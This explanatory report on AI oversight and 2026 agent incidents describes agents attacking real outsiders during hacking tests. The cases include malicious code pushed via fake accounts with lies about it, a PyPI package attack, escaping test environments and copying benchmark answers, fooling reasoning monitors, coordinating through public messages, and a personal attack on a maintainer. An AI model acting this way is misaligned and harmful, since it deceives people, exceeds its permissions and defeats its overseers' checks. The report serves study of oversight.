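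AI's lead tends to be largest in the fields near the top of the table, where results are easy to check. This helps oversight because people need to trust the system least there. Software is the worrying exception because AI is very good at it, companies give AI wide access, and a program can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

Even when people can check AI systems' work, there may be too much of it to review. On GDPval, expert review took about 24 times as long as GPT-5 took to do the work, so keeping up with 10,000 copies running continuously would require about 240,000 experts reviewing at all times.

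Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every action, but it works only for faults that repeat. If people review 1% of a system's actions, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). They have only a 1% chance of catching a harmful action that happens once, even if that one action is enough to cause a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think people can control AI systems without first making sure the systems' aims are right, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their methods include audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. The AI Futures Project agrees these methods are useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against a much more capable system that works against its overseers. It compares the situation to espionage, where an intelligence agency needs good computer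 security but also has to make sure its own employees aren't working for the other side.

Both sides have a point because they have different systems in mind. A limit on access works well against errors. But if a system looks for ways around the limit, how well the limit works depends on the skill of the people who designed it, so the size of the capability gap matters a great deal.

### Danger without superiority

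A system can also do harm because it is worse than people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

An AI agent that makes serious mistakes less often than people do can still make more of them in total. Suppose a clerk makes a serious mistake in one payment out of 1,000, and an AI agent in one out of 2,000. If the agent handles 100 times as many payments, it makes 50 times as many serious mistakes. Its mistakes may also be ones no clerk would make, which makes them harder to anticipate.

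*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 as a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. They agreed that an AI system may do a task well on average but do far worse than any person would in the worst case. A human travel agent asked for a flight to Paris might book an inconvenient one, but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. They thought that even in 2029 an AI agent might fail to book the flight and then lie about having done it.

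The two groups disagree about whether superintelligence is coming and whether people could control it. But they agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. That recommendation doesn't depend on AI being more intelligent than humans.

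## What do tests and incidents with autonomous AI show?

In 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders during several tests of their hacking skills. In most cases, broad access and poor judgement mattered more than any superiority over people. The main exception is an OpenAI test in which agents found their own way out of the test environment.

### Malicious code for a stranger's project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do.

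In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 said the code was an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious part again. The maintainer never approved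 the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

Broad permissions explain much of this. Mythos 5 didn't have to break out of anything, and nobody was watching the runs live. UK AISI noticed the attack only when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. The instructions didn't forbid deceiving people, and in some runs the instructions ruled out the intended solution by mistake. But AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

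Superior ability explains much less. Mythos 5 was skilled enough to get past GitHub's sign-up checks and keep up a campaign of deception, but it attacked an irrelevant project and failed to fool the people it wrote to. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment, which is ordinary good practice. This is only partly reassuring, because UK AISI says several of the attempts came close to succeeding and that alert people, rather than a reliable technical barrier, stopped them.

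### Calling it harmful and doing it anyway

According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Mythos 5's written reasoning changed during the attack. The model first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, but later wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

To find out whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, AISI's researchers replayed the run from just before the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and then let the agent continue on a simulated internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack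 would do harm.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is alarming for anyone who relies on instructions to control an agent. The prohibition was still more effective than the evidence that a real person would suffer, which had not prevented an attack in any observed replay.

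Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing with the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", though they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour.

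Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the behaviour concerning and acknowledges that it affected real people and organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

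AISI's researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking exercise and outsiders whom the agent could attack:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
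| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | outside the task or harmful |

Mythos 5.1 attacked 200 times less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It is unlikely to be much less capable, so the difference is probably in how inclined it is to attack. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits better alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

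GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might therefore behave better if it thought real people could get hurt, but the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

### How the agents reached real targets

Other companies had similar incidents, but the agents got internet access in different ways. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that AISI had allowed it on purpose, Anthropic and Meta had allowed it by accident, and OpenAI's agents had found a way out. He said nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

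Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents from hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The agents worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
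- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts after deciding that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that this was wrong, but in most replays it kept attacking.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

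These agents did more damage than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Their hacking skill clearly mattered, since they got into real systems, but it doesn't explain why they chose those targets. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that it had no permission, the rate of attacks dropped significantly, so better information partly fixed the problem for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

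Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a closer look, the company concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond those tasks.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic found the first three incidents, six runs in all, among about 141,000 runs in which it thought the agents could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500, but many of those agents may never have got online. At AISI, where the agents did have access, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. Anthropic later searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious.

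The newer models' results also vary widely between simulations. In Anthropic's version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. A low rate in one simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe elsewhere.

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 is the clearest case of superior ability. Two of its agents, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on an undisclosed model, were taking a hacking test. The Indian Express reports that they exploited weaknesses in the test environment and took the benchmark's answers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reporter.gr's *Το AI της Anthropic δημιούργησε ψεύτικες ταυτότητες για να εξαπατήσει ανθρώπους* reports that they escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

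In this case, the agents were skilled enough to gain access that the operator had tried to withhold. People fear the same from much more capable systems, although these agents were only trying to finish the test and OpenAI had deliberately given them more hacking capabilities than usual. Cheating of this kind is common. UK AISI reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

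Some critics suspected that AI companies were setting up such incidents to make their models look powerful or to bring in rules that would hurt competitors. Bruce Schneier does not think the companies are setting their models up to fail (*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

At least one incident happened outside testing. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, as Anthropic (2026) recounts in a survey of agents' misbehaviour. Writing the attack took no special skill, and the agent could do harm because it was free to publish without asking anyone.

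### Safe because it isn't capable enough

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is a reason to take the size of the capability gap seriously. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

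A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever it tends to do, but this protection weakens as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts serious harm on one in 1,000 occasions and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. It does serious harm on one occasion in 100,000. If a more capable model makes as many attempts but succeeds in half of them, it does serious harm on one occasion in 2,000. To keep the risk the same, developers would have to make it attempt harm 50 times less often.

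This is why GPT-5.5's score of 0% in AISI's scenarios is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of obstacles that a more capable model might get past. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the attack rate rose to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. If AI systems' time horizons keep doubling every few months, limited ability may not protect against attacks for long. But protection depends on how capable the models are compared with the people and software defending against them, so better defences would also help.

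A model can be better behaved than its predecessors and still carry more risk. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as apparently its best-aligned release yet. It was also much more capable, better at working around restrictions, and used with more autonomy than any earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's overall judgement that the risk was very low but higher than before.

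Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. A day of testing can't include many tasks that take an agent ten hours or more, and some of the runs behind the four incidents lasted that long.

Monitoring an agent while it works can catch what testing misses, but monitors can also be fooled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, and they would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour, as did the filters it had switched off for the test. Another set of filters, which blocks dangerous actions when the programming tool Claude Code works autonomously, would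 have stopped two of the three main incidents.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These measures work even if no one knows why Mythos 5 attacked.

### A model that OpenAI held back

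A model's propensities can also determine whether it is released. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

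OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found a fault, not because the model was too capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A benchmark of ability would not have revealed the fault and might have made GPT-6.1 Astra look ready. The decision to shelve it shows that a company can act on tests for such faults even when it has a commercial reason not to. But the tests may not catch every model with the same fault, since Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how far Mythos 5 would go.

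### Small mistakes, 10,000 times a day

Most harm from office agents is likely to be much more ordinary, such as an email sent to the wrong person. The WorkBench benchmark counts such mistakes. An agent gets 690 office tasks and 26 tools for working with a simulated calendar, inbox, customer database, project board and website statistics. A program then checks whether all the resulting data are correct.

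Styles and Miller (2026) report in *WorkBench Revisited* that the best agent in 2024, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43% of the WorkBench tasks, while the best in June 2026, which ran on Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%. The share of tasks with harmful side effects fell from 26% to 1.9%. Some of the improvement in completion came from corrections to the benchmark. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on both versions, it scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected one. Newer models may also have seen the tasks in training, because the answers have been public since 2024.

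For an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1.9% means

10,000 × 0.019 = 190 harmful side effects a day

or one every seven and a half minutes. Many would be trivial, like an unnecessary meeting. If only one in 1,000 were serious, there would still be a serious one every five days or so. Nobody knows in advance which 190 tasks will go wrong, so catching them all would mean checking all 10,000. At two minutes each, that would keep about 42 people busy for eight hours a day.

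Those 190 mistakes might still be fewer than people would make. WorkBench has no human baseline, and office workers also send emails to the wrong person. But a real inbox is much messier than the simulated one, so the rate of mistakes in real work could be higher than 1.9%.

Agents fail much less often than they used to, but when the best one fails, it has usually changed something it shouldn't have. Styles and Miller's figures show that Fable 5, the best agent, failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had harmful side effects, compared with less than half of GPT-4's failures. This contradicts their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

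Poor judgement combined with permission to act explains these mistakes well. In one task, the user thought that a colleague, Dmitri, might have overdue work and asked the agent to book a meeting with him if so. Two of Dmitri's tasks were due that day and unfinished, but none was overdue. The agent booked the meeting anyway. If it had needed the user's approval before changing the calendar, the same misjudgement would have taken the user a few seconds to correct.

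More capable models seem to make fewer errors of this kind, since those that completed the most WorkBench tasks generally did the least damage. It is less clear that they are also less reckless. Fable 5 has the best record on WorkBench, but Anthropic reports that in a simulated business it found excuses for fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical.

### Agents in teams

Testing one agent may not reveal how several will behave together. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects people when each assumes someone else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

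Extra agents don't necessarily make up for this. Suppose an agent working alone has a 90% chance of checking for a particular fault, but each member of a team of four has only a 30% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The team is therefore more likely than the single agent to miss the fault, even though each member is just as capable.

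Agents can also help one another break rules. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same exercise how to reuse its accounts. UK AISI reports that later agents found and used the accounts. The testers had set up the runs as separate attempts, but open internet access gave the agents a way to cooperate.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably make teams safer. Giving one agent responsibility for safety helped, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone.
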